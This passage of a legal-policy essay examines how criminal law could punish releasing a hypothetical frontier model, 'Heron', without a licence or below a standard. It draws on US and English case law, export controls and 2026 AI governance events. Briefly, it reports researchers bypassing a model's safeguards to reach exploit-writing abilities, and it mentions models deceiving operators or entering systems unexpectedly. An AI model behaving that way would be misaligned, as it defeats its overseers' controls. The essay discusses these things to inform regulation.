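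Later cases about trees show how this works for permits. Estates Gazette reports that a couple who had felled trees without a licence had to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that an exception applied to them. It also reports a case about a company that had cut down a protected tree, in which the court noted that a landowner can prove the tree's condition far more easily than the planning authority can.

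An English court would therefore probably make Tarnbrook prove that it had a licence. Under the standards-based clause, the prosecution would probably have to prove that Heron failed the test, because that failure makes the release wrongful, much as the strength of the powder made Hunt's possession of it unlawful.

That allocation depends partly on the drafting. Suppose Parliament wrote instead that nobody may deploy a covered model "unless it meets every standard in the Schedule". Prosecutors could argue that meeting the standards is an exception for Tarnbrook to prove. The practical point in *Hunt* would now help them, since Tarnbrook has the model, the training records and the engineers. With scores of 8 and 14, a court might be unable to tell whether Heron was over the limit. It would then acquit if the burden were on the prosecution, and convict if it were on Tarnbrook.

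Since the Human Rights Act 1998, English courts have been more reluctant to make defendants prove their innocence. In *DPP v Wright* (2009), a case about hunting with dogs, the High Court held that the accused only had to point to some evidence that the hunt was exempt. The prosecution then had to prove that it was not. A court might treat an AI offence the same way, particularly if the offence carried a long sentence.

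In the United States, more depends on where the exception appears in the statute. The leading Supreme Court case is *McKelvey et al. v. United States* (1922), in which five men in Idaho had used threats and gunfire to stop three herders from driving sheep across public land. A proviso in the statute they were charged under protected people who claimed the land in good faith, and the men objected that the indictment did not say they were outside it. The Court held that an indictment need not rule out an exception in a proviso or separate clause, and that whoever relies on the exception has to "set it up and establish it". The Justice Department's *Negativing Statutory Exceptions* repeats this rule as guidance for federal prosecutors.

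If the exception is part of the sentence that defines the crime, however, the general rule is that prosecutors must allege in the indictment that it does not apply, according to the Sixth Circuit (1918), a federal appeal court. Both model clauses include the exception in that sentence, so American prosecutors would have to allege that Heron had no licence and would normally have to prove it.

If Congress moved the words about licences into a separate section, Tarnbrook would have to raise the issue of a licence itself. The U.S. District Court for the District of Alaska took this approach in 1886, when it required a man accused of selling spirits in Sitka to produce his licence because he knew best whether he had one. But modern courts usually require less of the accused than *McKelvey* might suggest. In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court required a doctor accused of unlawful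 prescribing to produce only some evidence that he was authorised. The government then had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he was not.

These rules will rarely affect a developer that never applied for a licence, because it has no licence to produce. They matter more when a licence exists but its scope is in doubt. If Tarnbrook answered a charge about the retrained May version by producing its February licence, an American prosecutor would then have to prove that the licence did not cover that version.

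### Knowing the facts and knowing the rule

Most serious crimes require knowledge, but a statute that uses the word "knowingly" can leave it unclear what the accused must have known. Tarnbrook might know that Heron gives usable help on 14 requests without knowing that the limit is 10. Or it might know the limit but be wrong about how many requests Heron gives usable help on.

In *United States v. International Minerals & Chemical Corp* (1971), the government accused a company of shipping sulphuric and hydrofluosilicic acid without writing "Corrosive Liquid" on the shipping papers, as a safety regulation required. The statute punished anyone who "knowingly violates" such a regulation with up to a year in prison. The U.S. Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the prosecution had to prove knowledge of the facts but not of the regulation. A shipper who honestly thought the acid was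 distilled water would be innocent, but one who knew it was acid would be guilty even if they had never heard of the labelling rule.

The Court reasoned that anyone who handles dangerous products should expect regulation. It added that pencils, dental floss and paper clips might be different, because punishing someone who had no reason to expect a rule could be unfair. Large AI developers would struggle to argue that they had no reason to expect rules on frontier models, because they have often warned about the dangers themselves.

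If the word "knowingly" were added to the standards-based clause, a court following this approach would convict a company that knew Heron's score, even if it had not read the Schedule. The court would acquit Tarnbrook if the company honestly believed its February score of 8. This would protect developers considerably, but it would also reward those who test badly. A legislature could deal with this by making it a separate offence to release a model without testing it properly.

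Justice Stewart, dissenting, thought the ruling would make little difference to regular shippers, because juries would readily infer that people in the business knew its rules. He worried about the "casual shipper" who sends one package in a lifetime and leaves the paperwork to the carrier. Under an AI law, a student who copies Heron's files to a public website could be in a similar position. The student may know what Heron can do but not know that a standard applies to it.

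A knowledge requirement can also help a vague rule survive a legal challenge. *International Minerals* discusses an earlier case, *Boyce Motor Lines v. United States* (1952), about a regulation that required drivers with dangerous cargo to avoid congested places and tunnels "so far as practicable". The haulage company argued that the rule was too vague to be a crime. The Court upheld it, partly because the government would have to prove that the company knew of a safer, practicable route and deliberately took the dangerous one, or that it wilfully failed to look for a safer one. A standard that required "adequate testing" might be upheld for the same reason if prosecutors had to prove that Tarnbrook knew of a better test it could practicably have run and chose not to run it.

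### When the missing permission is what makes it wrong

*Ruan* concerned defendants' knowledge that their conduct was unauthorised. Two doctors, Ruan and Kahn, were licensed to prescribe opioids, but federal law authorises a prescription only if it has a legitimate medical purpose and the doctor is acting in the usual course of practice. The trial judges told the juries, roughly, to measure the doctors against accepted medical standards. Ruan was sentenced to more than 20 years in prison and Kahn to 25, according to the opinion on FindLaw.

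The Supreme Court set aside the appeal court decisions that had upheld the convictions. The statute made it a crime, "except as authorized", to dispense these drugs "knowingly or intentionally", and the Court held that "knowingly or intentionally" also applies to the lack of authorisation. So the prosecution had to prove that each doctor knew or intended that his prescriptions were unauthorised. The Court rejected the government's proposal to convict doctors who had made no objectively reasonable effort to stay within the rules, because guilt would then depend on what a hypothetical reasonable doctor would have thought.

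The Court reasoned that prescribing is normally useful, so the missing authorisation is what makes it wrong. It also pointed to the severe penalties and the vague regulation. Releasing an AI model is also normally lawful and often useful, so a licence-based offence that used the word "knowingly" and carried a ten-year sentence would probably require proof that Tarnbrook knew it had no valid licence. A simple licence requirement would raise less concern about vagueness, though.

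Like the wilfulness requirement in nuclear law, *Ruan* would help Tarnbrook most if it honestly but wrongly believed that the February licence covered the May version. If its reading of the licence was very poor, though, the jury might doubt that the belief was honest.

Even after *Ruan*, lawyers have disagreed about what judges should tell juries. In their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2023), Ruan's side said that the appeal courts were divided and asked the Supreme Court to decide whether a trial judge may use the medical regulation in place of the statute's words about authorisation.

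Courts have been less lenient with people who have a permit and break its conditions. In *United States v. Weitzenhoff* (1993), two managers of a Honolulu sewage plant had sludge pumped into the ocean and said they believed their permit allowed it. The appeal court upheld their convictions under the Clean Water Act, which makes it a felony to "knowingly" violate a permit condition. It held that the government had to prove they knew what they were discharging, but not that they knew it broke the permit. Carmichael, then a law student at Indiana University, criticised the result as strict liability created by judges and thought it dangerous for both the environment and managers.

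*Weitzenhoff* is hard to reconcile with the spirit of *Ruan*, although *Ruan* was about a different statute. The *Weitzenhoff* court reasoned that people expect the government to regulate sewage, as they do acid. Several judges who wanted the full court to rehear the case objected that this expectation was not enough for a felony conviction. If a court applied *Weitzenhoff*'s approach to an AI licence, Tarnbrook's honest belief that its licence allowed the May update would be no defence.

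### The hazardous-waste offence

American law on hazardous waste puts the two designs side by side in one sentence. Section 6928(d)(2) of Title 42, in the U.S. Code's *Federal enforcement*, applies to any person who "knowingly" treats, stores or disposes of hazardous waste in one of three situations:

- (A) without a permit;
- (B) in "knowing violation" of a material condition or requirement of the permit;
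- (C) in "knowing violation" of a material requirement of the standards for sites with interim status, which are mostly existing sites waiting for a permit decision.

Paragraph (A) creates a licence-based offence, (B) punishes breaking the terms of a licence, and (C) is close to a standards-based offence. Each carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $50,000 for each day of violation. Both maximums double for a repeat offender.

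The word "knowing" appears again in (B) and (C) but not in (A). That omission led to a long disagreement among the federal appeal courts, each of which covers a group of states.

*United States of America v. Johnson & Towers, Inc* (Third Circuit, 1984) involved a New Jersey company that overhauled large vehicles. Its workers drained used degreasing chemicals into a tank and pumped them into a trench that ran to a creek. The company, which had never applied for a permit, pleaded guilty. The government also charged a foreman and a service manager, neither of whom was responsible for obtaining permits.

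The court held that the offence could apply to employees, but only if they knew that the company needed a permit and did not have one. It saw no sense in protecting a permit holder who broke a condition unknowingly while convicting a worker who did not know that a permit was missing. To make the prosecution's task easier, it allowed juries to infer the required knowledge from a person's responsible position in the company.

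The Ninth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *United States of America v. Douglas Hoflin* (1989). Hoflin, director of public works for the city of Ocean Shores, Washington, had employees bury fourteen drums of leftover road paint, some rusted and leaking, at the city's sewage works. The plant's director had warned him that this might jeopardise one of the plant's permits. Hoflin argued that the jury should have had to find that he knew the city had no permit to dispose of the paint.

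The court disagreed because Congress had put "knowing" into (B) and left it out of (A), and reading the word into (A) would make its presence in (B) pointless. The judges also thought the difference made sense, since a permit holder has told the regulator what it is doing, while someone who never applies hides the activity from the regulator. To be convicted, Hoflin still had to know that the waste could be harmful, but the jury had found that he did.

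Most courts followed *Hoflin*. In *United States v. Wagner* (1994), the Seventh Circuit sided with four other circuits on this point and counted the Third Circuit as the only exception. Wagner's photo-etching business had kept more than 150 drums of ferric chloride and left many behind when it moved to Florida.

*Hoflin* seems to be the better reading of that statute, since the contrast between the paragraphs is hard to explain away. Its policy argument is also persuasive for AI. A developer that applies for a licence and then misreads a condition is less of a threat to the licensing system than one that never applies, so it reasonably gets more protection. But *Ruan* has strengthened the case for requiring knowledge when the sentence is long, and an AI statute might not contain the contrast that decided *Hoflin*. Congress could prevent the dispute by stating whether the accused must know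 that they have no licence.

Someone who relies on another person's permit is in a different position. Section 6928(d)(1) makes it a crime to knowingly transport hazardous waste to a site that has no permit. The Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Speach* summarises a Ninth Circuit ruling that transporters are guilty only if they know the site has no permit. Otherwise the offence would cover a driver who innocently relied on a site's fraudulent certificate. The Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Hayes Int'l Corp* (1986) reports a similar ruling, and adds that prosecutors can prove this knowledge with circumstantial evidence. For instance, a disposal price far below the market rate might suggest that the customer knew something was wrong.

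This reasoning would protect the cloud provider that offers Heron after seeing what looks like a valid licence, but not a provider that deliberately avoided asking about the licence, if prosecutors could show it had guessed that there was no valid one.

The table applies each approach to Tarnbrook, assuming that the AI offence uses the word "knowingly".

| Approach | What Tarnbrook would have to know | What it would not have to know |
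|---|---|---|
| ***International Minerals* (1971)** | That Heron gives usable help on more than 10 requests | That the Pathogen Standard exists |
| ***Johnson & Towers* (1984)** | That Heron needed a licence and had none | That releasing it was a crime |
| ***Hoflin* (1989)** | That Heron could be dangerous | That it had no licence |
| ***Weitzenhoff* (1993)** | That it had released the May version | That the February licence did not allow this |
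| ***Ruan* (2022)** | That the release was unauthorised | Which section of the statute it was breaking |

The waste statute has a heavier offence for someone who also knows that the violation puts another person in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is fifteen years in prison for an individual and a $1 million fine for an organisation. To convict an individual of this offence, prosecutors must prove what he or she actually knew, and they can't attribute a colleague's knowledge to the accused. But they can use evidence that the accused took steps to avoid finding out. If Tarnbrook's chief executive had told the testing team never to send her bad results in writing, prosecutors could use that instruction as evidence against her.

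Anyone who violates any requirement of the hazardous-waste rules can face a civil penalty of up to $25,000 a day, under a provision that does not mention knowledge.

Even a knowing breach may not be enough for a conviction if the rule is unclear. The Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Heuer* (1993) describes a manager at a propellant maker whose conviction for breaching a permit was overturned on appeal because permit conditions must be clear. The court still upheld convictions under (A) for having no permit. If an AI licence required Tarnbrook to return after any "significant" retraining, a conviction for breaching that condition could fail for the same reason.

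### Can Tarnbrook attack the rule itself?

Tarnbrook could argue that the standard was never valid, rather than dispute what it did. Where the law makes no special provision, defendants in American and English courts can often make this argument at a criminal trial. In *Boddington v British Transport Police* (1998), for example, the House of Lords allowed a man accused of smoking on a train to argue that the ban was unlawful, though he lost.

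A statute can restrict a defendant's ability to challenge a standard in a criminal trial. In the 1970s, the American Clean Air Act required anyone who objected to a new "emission standard" to go to a single appeal court in Washington within 30 days. After that, nobody could challenge the standard in a criminal trial. The U.S. Supreme Court considered this restriction in *Adamo Wrecking Co. v. United States* (1978).

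Adamo demolished a building in Detroit and was charged with breaking a federal rule that required demolition companies to wet and remove asbestos insulation before knocking down the structure around it. The Environmental Protection Agency called this an emission standard, although the rule set no limit on how much asbestos could escape. Adamo argued that a list of working methods was not an emission standard, so breaking it was not the crime in the indictment.

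The Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four. It held that a trial court could decide whether a standard was, on its face, the kind of rule that Congress meant, but not whether it was wise or whether the agency had followed the right procedure. Justice Rehnquist wrote that Congress had not empowered the agency to make something an emission standard just by calling it one. The Clean Air Act referred to setting each standard at a "level", which suggested a number. The Court also applied the rule that doubts about the meaning of a criminal statute favour the accused.

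The agency took this approach because it found that its first proposal, a ban on all visible asbestos dust from demolitions, would make much of the work impossible. Justice Stevens pointed out in dissent that nobody could measure asbestos emissions numerically. If the agency could set only numerical limits, he said, Congress had given it an impossible task.

AI regulators could easily end up in the same position. The Regulator could set a numerical limit on Heron's help with pathogens, but perhaps not on its tendency to deceive its operators. To address deception, it might instead require an independent team to study every model for 30 days before release. The standards-based clause makes it an offence to deploy a model that "does not meet a standard". Tarnbrook could argue that a model cannot meet or fail a rule about how long people study it, so the rule is not a standard. On the reasoning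 in *Adamo*, Tarnbrook might well win, even if it had deliberately skipped the study.

Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977 to let the Environmental Protection Agency prescribe a "design, equipment, work practice, or operational standard" where a numerical limit was not feasible. An AI statute could likewise authorise standards for both models and developers' procedures from the outset, and make breach of either an offence.

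Defendants could still raise objections. In *United States v. San Diego Gas & Electric Co.*, a later prosecution for breaking asbestos work rules, defence-side groups complained that there was no evidence that even one fibre had escaped (Popeo, 2008). That objection is about fairness rather than validity, and a work-practice rule exists partly because escaped fibres are so hard to detect.

Congress would also have to decide whether to copy the 30-day limit. The limit gives everyone one answer on whether the Pathogen Standard is good science, so that every trial doesn't become an argument about it. But Justice Powell, who voted with the majority in *Adamo*, doubted that the limit was constitutional. He thought it unrealistic to expect small contractors across the country to read every new rule in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, and sue within a month. The limit would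 be fairer if it applied only to frontier developers, because they employ people to do this and the student with a copy of Heron doesn't.

Under a licence-based clause, Tarnbrook would be more likely to challenge the Regulator's decision than the rule. Suppose it applied for a licence, the Regulator refused for a bad reason, and Tarnbrook released Heron anyway. In *Poulos v. New Hampshire* (1953), officials wrongly refused a man a licence for a religious meeting in a park, and he held it anyway. The US Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he should have gone to court to get the licence instead of ignoring the refusal. A court would probably treat Tarnbrook the same way. The licence-based design therefore makes it much harder for a defendant to reopen safety questions at trial, but also makes a fair and quick appeal against refusals more important.

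### The 2025 executive order

Prosecutors also have to decide whether a case belongs in a criminal court. In May 2025, the Trump administration issued Executive Order 14294, which discourages criminal enforcement of federal regulations. The order says that the Code of Federal Regulations runs to more than 175,000 pages and that nobody knows how many crimes it contains.

The order disfavours strict liability and tells agencies to consider civil or administrative penalties for strict liability offences. An agency that still wants to create one by regulation must send it to the White House office that reviews significant rules. The order also gave agencies a year to publish a list of their regulatory crimes and the mental state each requires. It "strongly discouraged" criminal enforcement of any crime not listed.

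Under the order, an agency considering whether to refer a case to prosecutors should weigh the harm or risk of harm, the potential gain to the accused, the accused's specialised knowledge or licence in the industry, and any evidence that the accused knew the conduct was unlawful. Most of these factors would count against a frontier developer. Tarnbrook has expert staff, stands to earn a great deal from Heron and may be putting many people at risk. The student would be much more likely to avoid prosecution.

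The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes the policy more narrowly than the order does. It says that prosecutions should be for people who knowingly violate regulations and "cause significant harm", while the order refers to "causing or risking" substantial public harm. The difference matters for AI because both model clauses are meant to apply before anyone is hurt. An official who relied only on the fact sheet might wrongly conclude that such cases have no priority.

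The order is more likely to affect standards than a bare licence requirement, but it could also affect a licence-based offence if an agency's regulations defined which models needed a licence.

Tarnbrook could not use the order as a defence, because it expressly creates no enforceable rights against the government. A later president could also revoke it, as the Biden administration did with a similar order from Trump's first term (Bragg, McQuaid and Reynolds, 2025, *Key Insights on President Trump's Executive Order Limiting Criminal Enforcement*). If Congress wants a mental element to outlast a change of president, it has to put it in the statute.

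## Is there a regulator that could license models, or a standard clear enough to convict on?

The licence-based clause needs a regulator able to decide whether Heron should have a licence, and the standards-based clause needs a text like the Pathogen Standard. As of December 2026, no federal agency in the United States has a general power to license AI models, and no official American document sets a limit as definite as 10 usable answers in 1,000. But federal officials improvised something close to a licensing system during the summer, and several governments and companies have published texts that a legislature might try to turn into a standard.

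### What a licensing regulator would need

Punishing a developer for releasing a model without a licence is fair only if a careful developer could have got one. If the Regulator had 200 applications and four examiners, Tarnbrook might wait a year however careful it was, and the offence would in effect ban the release.

Existing licensing agencies are large, and slow compared with AI development. The FDA employs well over ten thousand people and aims to decide a standard new drug application in ten months. The NRC took more than three years to review NuScale's small reactor design. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 in June 2026 and had a more capable model, Astra, close to release within months. A ten-month review of GPT-5.6 would have ended after a better model had overtaken it.

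Governments employ people who can test frontier models. Britain's AI Security Institute has a large technical team, and the US Commerce Department has a smaller centre that tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the US government, the British institute, private organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards on its Fable 5 model before launch. So the expertise exists, at least for a few models a year from companies that cooperate. A licensing agency could refuse a company a licence until it cooperated.

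Examiners would need more access than an ordinary customer has. They would need a version of Heron with its refusals switched off to learn whether it can help with a pathogen, as well as the customer version to learn whether Tarnbrook's safeguards work. EU law has gone furthest in providing for this. Since August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to demand access to general-purpose models for evaluation and to require a developer to restrict or withdraw one. Developers don't need the office's approval before releasing a model, but it has many of the powers that a licensing agency would use.

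### Voluntary review in the United States

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which directed agencies to design a voluntary system for reviewing models with advanced hacking abilities. Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model is covered, and can then give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing the model to other trusted partners. It can also work with officials to choose those partners.

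According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an earlier draft allowed 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14. The final order says that nothing in its section on model releases authorises mandatory licensing.

Secret tests are tolerable in a voluntary system because nobody goes to prison for misjudging whether a model falls under them. In a licence-based offence, the tests would determine who had to apply for a licence. Tarnbrook could ask the NSA about Heron, but a student who copied Heron's files would not know to ask. The tests also cover only hacking, so a model that could design a pathogen but not break into a network would need no review.

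The first big release after the order came before the system was ready. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before launch. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wanted to be sure that every relevant part of government had tested and approved the model.

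OpenAI agreed, and announced a limited release on 26 June in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), but said this kind of access process should not become "the long-term default". OpenAI shared customers' names and the government gave feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). The public release followed on 9 July, after what OpenAI called a green light from the government. Altman said the company had made "many changes" during the talks but did not say what they were, according to *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026). He approved of government testing as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick".

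The process was quick, with only 13 days between the limited and public releases. That is some evidence that a regulator could review a frontier model in weeks, although officials had seen the model earlier and OpenAI was eager to help. It is harder to judge whether the process was fair or understandable. Nobody outside could tell whether Altman's "many changes" to GPT-5.6 were trivial, and other developers could not learn from any that made it safer.

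Astra went through the review later in the year. OpenAI had rated the model "critical" for hacking ability, the first of its models to reach that level. Altman told Axios that the review was voluntary but that "we of course did it." Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* reports that the White House does not plan to publish the framework it uses.

No law required OpenAI to wait in either case, so ignoring officials would not in itself have been a crime. Even so, Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the government's approach "a backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, called it "informal" licensing without consistent rules. Roytburg and Nolan also report concern that officials could favour some companies, because there are no published criteria and no appeal. Those omissions would matter even more with a criminal penalty.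 Under *Poulos*, a developer who was wrongly refused would have to go to court, which is reasonable only if the developer can obtain a decision and have it reviewed.

### The export order against Anthropic

The government's other intervention in June was compulsory. In a letter on 12 June, Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or a related model, Mythos 5. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

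Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has often sent such letters to companies selling chips to China, but had never sent one this broad. The letter covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic.

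| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| **12 June** | Lutnick imposes the licence requirement; Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| **18 June** | Four members of the House of Representatives ask what criteria he applied |
| **23 June** | Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sues |
| **26 June** | Lutnick lets listed partners use Mythos 5 without a licence |
| **30 June** | Lutnick withdraws the requirement for both models |

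Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented Legion. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones in that time, so Americans also lost access to the models under a rule about exports.

Accounts of the danger differ. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reporting that researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and gained access to abilities such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed found only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. The company had an obvious interest in downplaying the problem, but the government published neither its evidence nor its reasons, so outsiders could not check either account.

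Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet make safeguards that nobody can bypass, and that recalling a model over one narrow bypass would halt new releases across the industry if the same standard applied to everyone. A licensing agency would have to decide how serious a bypass must be before it refuses or revokes a licence, and developers would want that answer in writing before release. Anthropic said it supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a process set out in statute.

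The four House members asked for much the same thing in their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether rival models had the same ability, who could restore access and how long a licence decision would take. Two of the signatories, Obernolte and Lieu, went on to sponsor their own AI bills. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of export controls, later told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

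The episode also shows how hard it is to define what a licence covers. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some safeguards removed, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains. On 26 June, officials released the less protected version first, because only selected organisations would use it. Smillie reports that the remaining restrictions ended after Anthropic created more safeguards. So officials were judging a combination of model, safeguards and customers. If Heron's licence covered only the trained model, Tarnbrook could switch off a safeguard the next day without breaching the licence.

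### Is unlicensed deployment already an export crime?

Section 4819 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Penalties*, makes it unlawful to violate an export order, regulation or licence. A wilful violation carries up to twenty years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The civil penalty is up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and the civil provision does not mention wilfulness. Nuclear law divides criminal and civil penalties in the same way.

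Suppose Lutnick sends Tarnbrook a similar letter about Heron on 1 March. Tarnbrook opens the model to customers the next day without a licence, and one of the first is a company in Lyon. If the order is valid, this looks a lot like the licence-based offence, with exporting in place of deploying. The letter would make wilfulness fairly easy to prove, because Lutnick had told Tarnbrook exactly what it could not do.

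Tarnbrook's best argument would be that it exported nothing. The customer in Lyon types a question and gets an answer, while Heron stays on a computer in Virginia. According to Mayer Brown, remote use of software is not an export under the department's published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, provided that no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law may not cover it.

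Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reaches a similar view and calls the legal basis of the June order "novel and uncertain". Under export rules, giving a foreign national in the United States a finished program is not an export, even though a determined engineer can sometimes work backwards from the program to its source code. The essay uses this comparison to answer the government's likely argument that access to a model might amount to releasing the technology, because a foreign company could send the model millions of questions and train a copy on the answers, a technique called distillation.

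The argument that Tarnbrook commits a crime is much stronger if it sends Heron's files to Lyon, because the files are the technology itself. Even then, prosecutors would probably need a letter naming Heron. The Biden administration wrote a general rule controlling the files of advanced models, but the Trump administration abandoned it in 2025.

Publishing the files for anyone to download may carry less legal risk for Tarnbrook than sending them to one customer, because export rules exempt software that is already widely available. That would be a strange result for a safety law, since a developer cannot reverse an open release.

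Export law can therefore make it a crime to hand over the files of a named model without a licence. No court has tested whether it can also be applied to ordinary access over the internet. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* notes that Legion dropped its lawsuit once access returned. Export law also doesn't reach an American company that serves only American citizens and permanent residents, however dangerous its model is. A letter binds only the company that receives it, so a rival with an equally capable model could carry on as before.

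The executive order's statement about licensing would not help Tarnbrook. It limits how officials may read one section of that order, and the June letter relied on a different law.

### Does every update need a new licence?

Developers retrain models, adjust safeguards and add tools many times a year. If each change needed a new licence, the Regulator would spend much of its time on harmless ones. If none did, Tarnbrook could get a licence for a weak model in February and turn it into a dangerous one by May.

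The FDA faces a smaller version of this problem with medical devices that use AI, such as software that looks for tumours in scans. It deals with this through a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes the changes it plans to make. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains that the agency reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can then make those changes without applying again for each one.

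A plan has to describe the changes, explain how the maker will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The testing part covers the data, the retraining method, the performance checks and the procedure for sending out the update. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, notes that the FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes in each plan, so a promise to "keep improving accuracy" would be too vague.

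Congress gave these plans a legal basis in the U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices*. Under that section, a change that is consistent with the plan doesn't need a new application. The section applies both to high-risk devices, which need full approval, and to devices that the FDA clears because they resemble something already on sale. Changes outside the plan can still need a new submission, according to Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. Healthcare Dive reports that every change must also stay within the device's intended use, and that the FDA has already authorised such plans for several classes of device.

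Heron's February licence could include a similar plan. It might let Tarnbrook retrain the model on newer documents, as long as each version gives usable help on no more than 10 of the 1,000 pathogen requests.

| What Tarnbrook does in May | Result under the plan |
|---|---|
| **Retrains Heron on newer documents; it scores 7** | Release allowed without a new licence |
| **Retrains Heron in the same way; it scores 14** | The old licence does not cover this version |
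| **Connects Heron to laboratory robots** | New application needed, whatever the score |

This would answer the question raised by both the licence-based clause and the trials about the May version. A prosecutor could compare the update with the plan instead of arguing whether the retraining was "significant".

The method suits medical devices better than frontier models, though. The FDA can check whether an updated tumour detector still detects tumours well, but Heron has no single intended use, and retraining it to write better software might also make it better at hacking. A plan for Heron would have to require tests for abilities that nobody meant to add. It would also have to set pass marks for those tests, or the licence would be as unclear as a vague standard.

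### Could a court apply the texts that exist?

An engineer could not tell before release whether a model complied with most of the leading AI safety texts, because these texts describe how a company should manage risk but leave the company to decide how much risk is acceptable.

The best-known American text is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It is voluntary and organises the work under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. One of its recommended outcomes is that a company shows its system is safe and that the remaining risk is within the company's tolerance. NIST deliberately does not say what that tolerance should be, so Tarnbrook could accept a score of 14, a more cautious rival could reject it, and both would be following the framework. Under NIST's later draft guidance on the misuse of powerful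 models, developers should set thresholds, but they still choose the level themselves.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is more demanding. Developers of the most capable models can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter must examine the risks of biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must define levels of risk in measurable terms, test their models and decide whether the result is acceptable. The code therefore requires something like the Pathogen Standard, but Tarnbrook would write it.

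Some parts of the code would be easy to apply in court. For example, a developer has two days to send a first report if its model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. But a developer could release a very dangerous model and still meet that deadline.

High-risk systems, such as Tarnbrook's triage product, come under different EU rules. European standards bodies are writing harmonised standards for these systems, and a company that follows a standard the Commission has accepted is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the AI Act. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, largely because the standards companies needed were late. For listed uses such as hiring and emergency triage, the duties now start on 2 December 2027, fourteen months after Italy's Article 437-bis took effect.

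Even finished standards may not settle what counts as accurate enough. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and requires providers to declare the level their system reaches. A standard could give Tarnbrook a method for measuring how often its product misjudges feverish toddlers, but set no maximum error rate.

### California and the companies' own frameworks

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some company-written rules legally binding. It applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. That total includes later fine-tuning, so Heron's extra 0.05 × 10^26 operations would count. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, tests against them, applies safeguards and uses outside assessors.

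SB 53 also sets a definite deadline for developers to report a critical safety incident, which is 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Each breach can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million, which only the state's attorney general can seek. Breaching a framework is not a criminal offence.

A prosecutor could quite easily prove that a company had published no framework, but how hard it would be to prove that the company had broken one would depend on the framework's wording. OpenAI's framework describes a model as "critical" for hacking if, roughly, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Lawyers could argue at length about what "many" and "well-defended" mean.

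The result also depends on how hard the testers try. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the GPT-5.6 family, found flaws in two web browsers, along with some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack "under the conditions tested". More time or better tools might have changed the result. A criminal standard would have to specify those conditions, including how long the test runs and which tools the model can use.

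### The White House accord

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord had no deadlines at first, but in December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" in place by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

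The accord's "minimum standards" are commitments about each company's internal rules. The controls are meant to monitor, among other things, whether models get into computer systems in unexpected ways, which is close to what happened at Hugging Face. If the companies publish precise rules on that, a legislature could borrow them. But Stan (2026) observes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A court could not enforce the accord in its present form.

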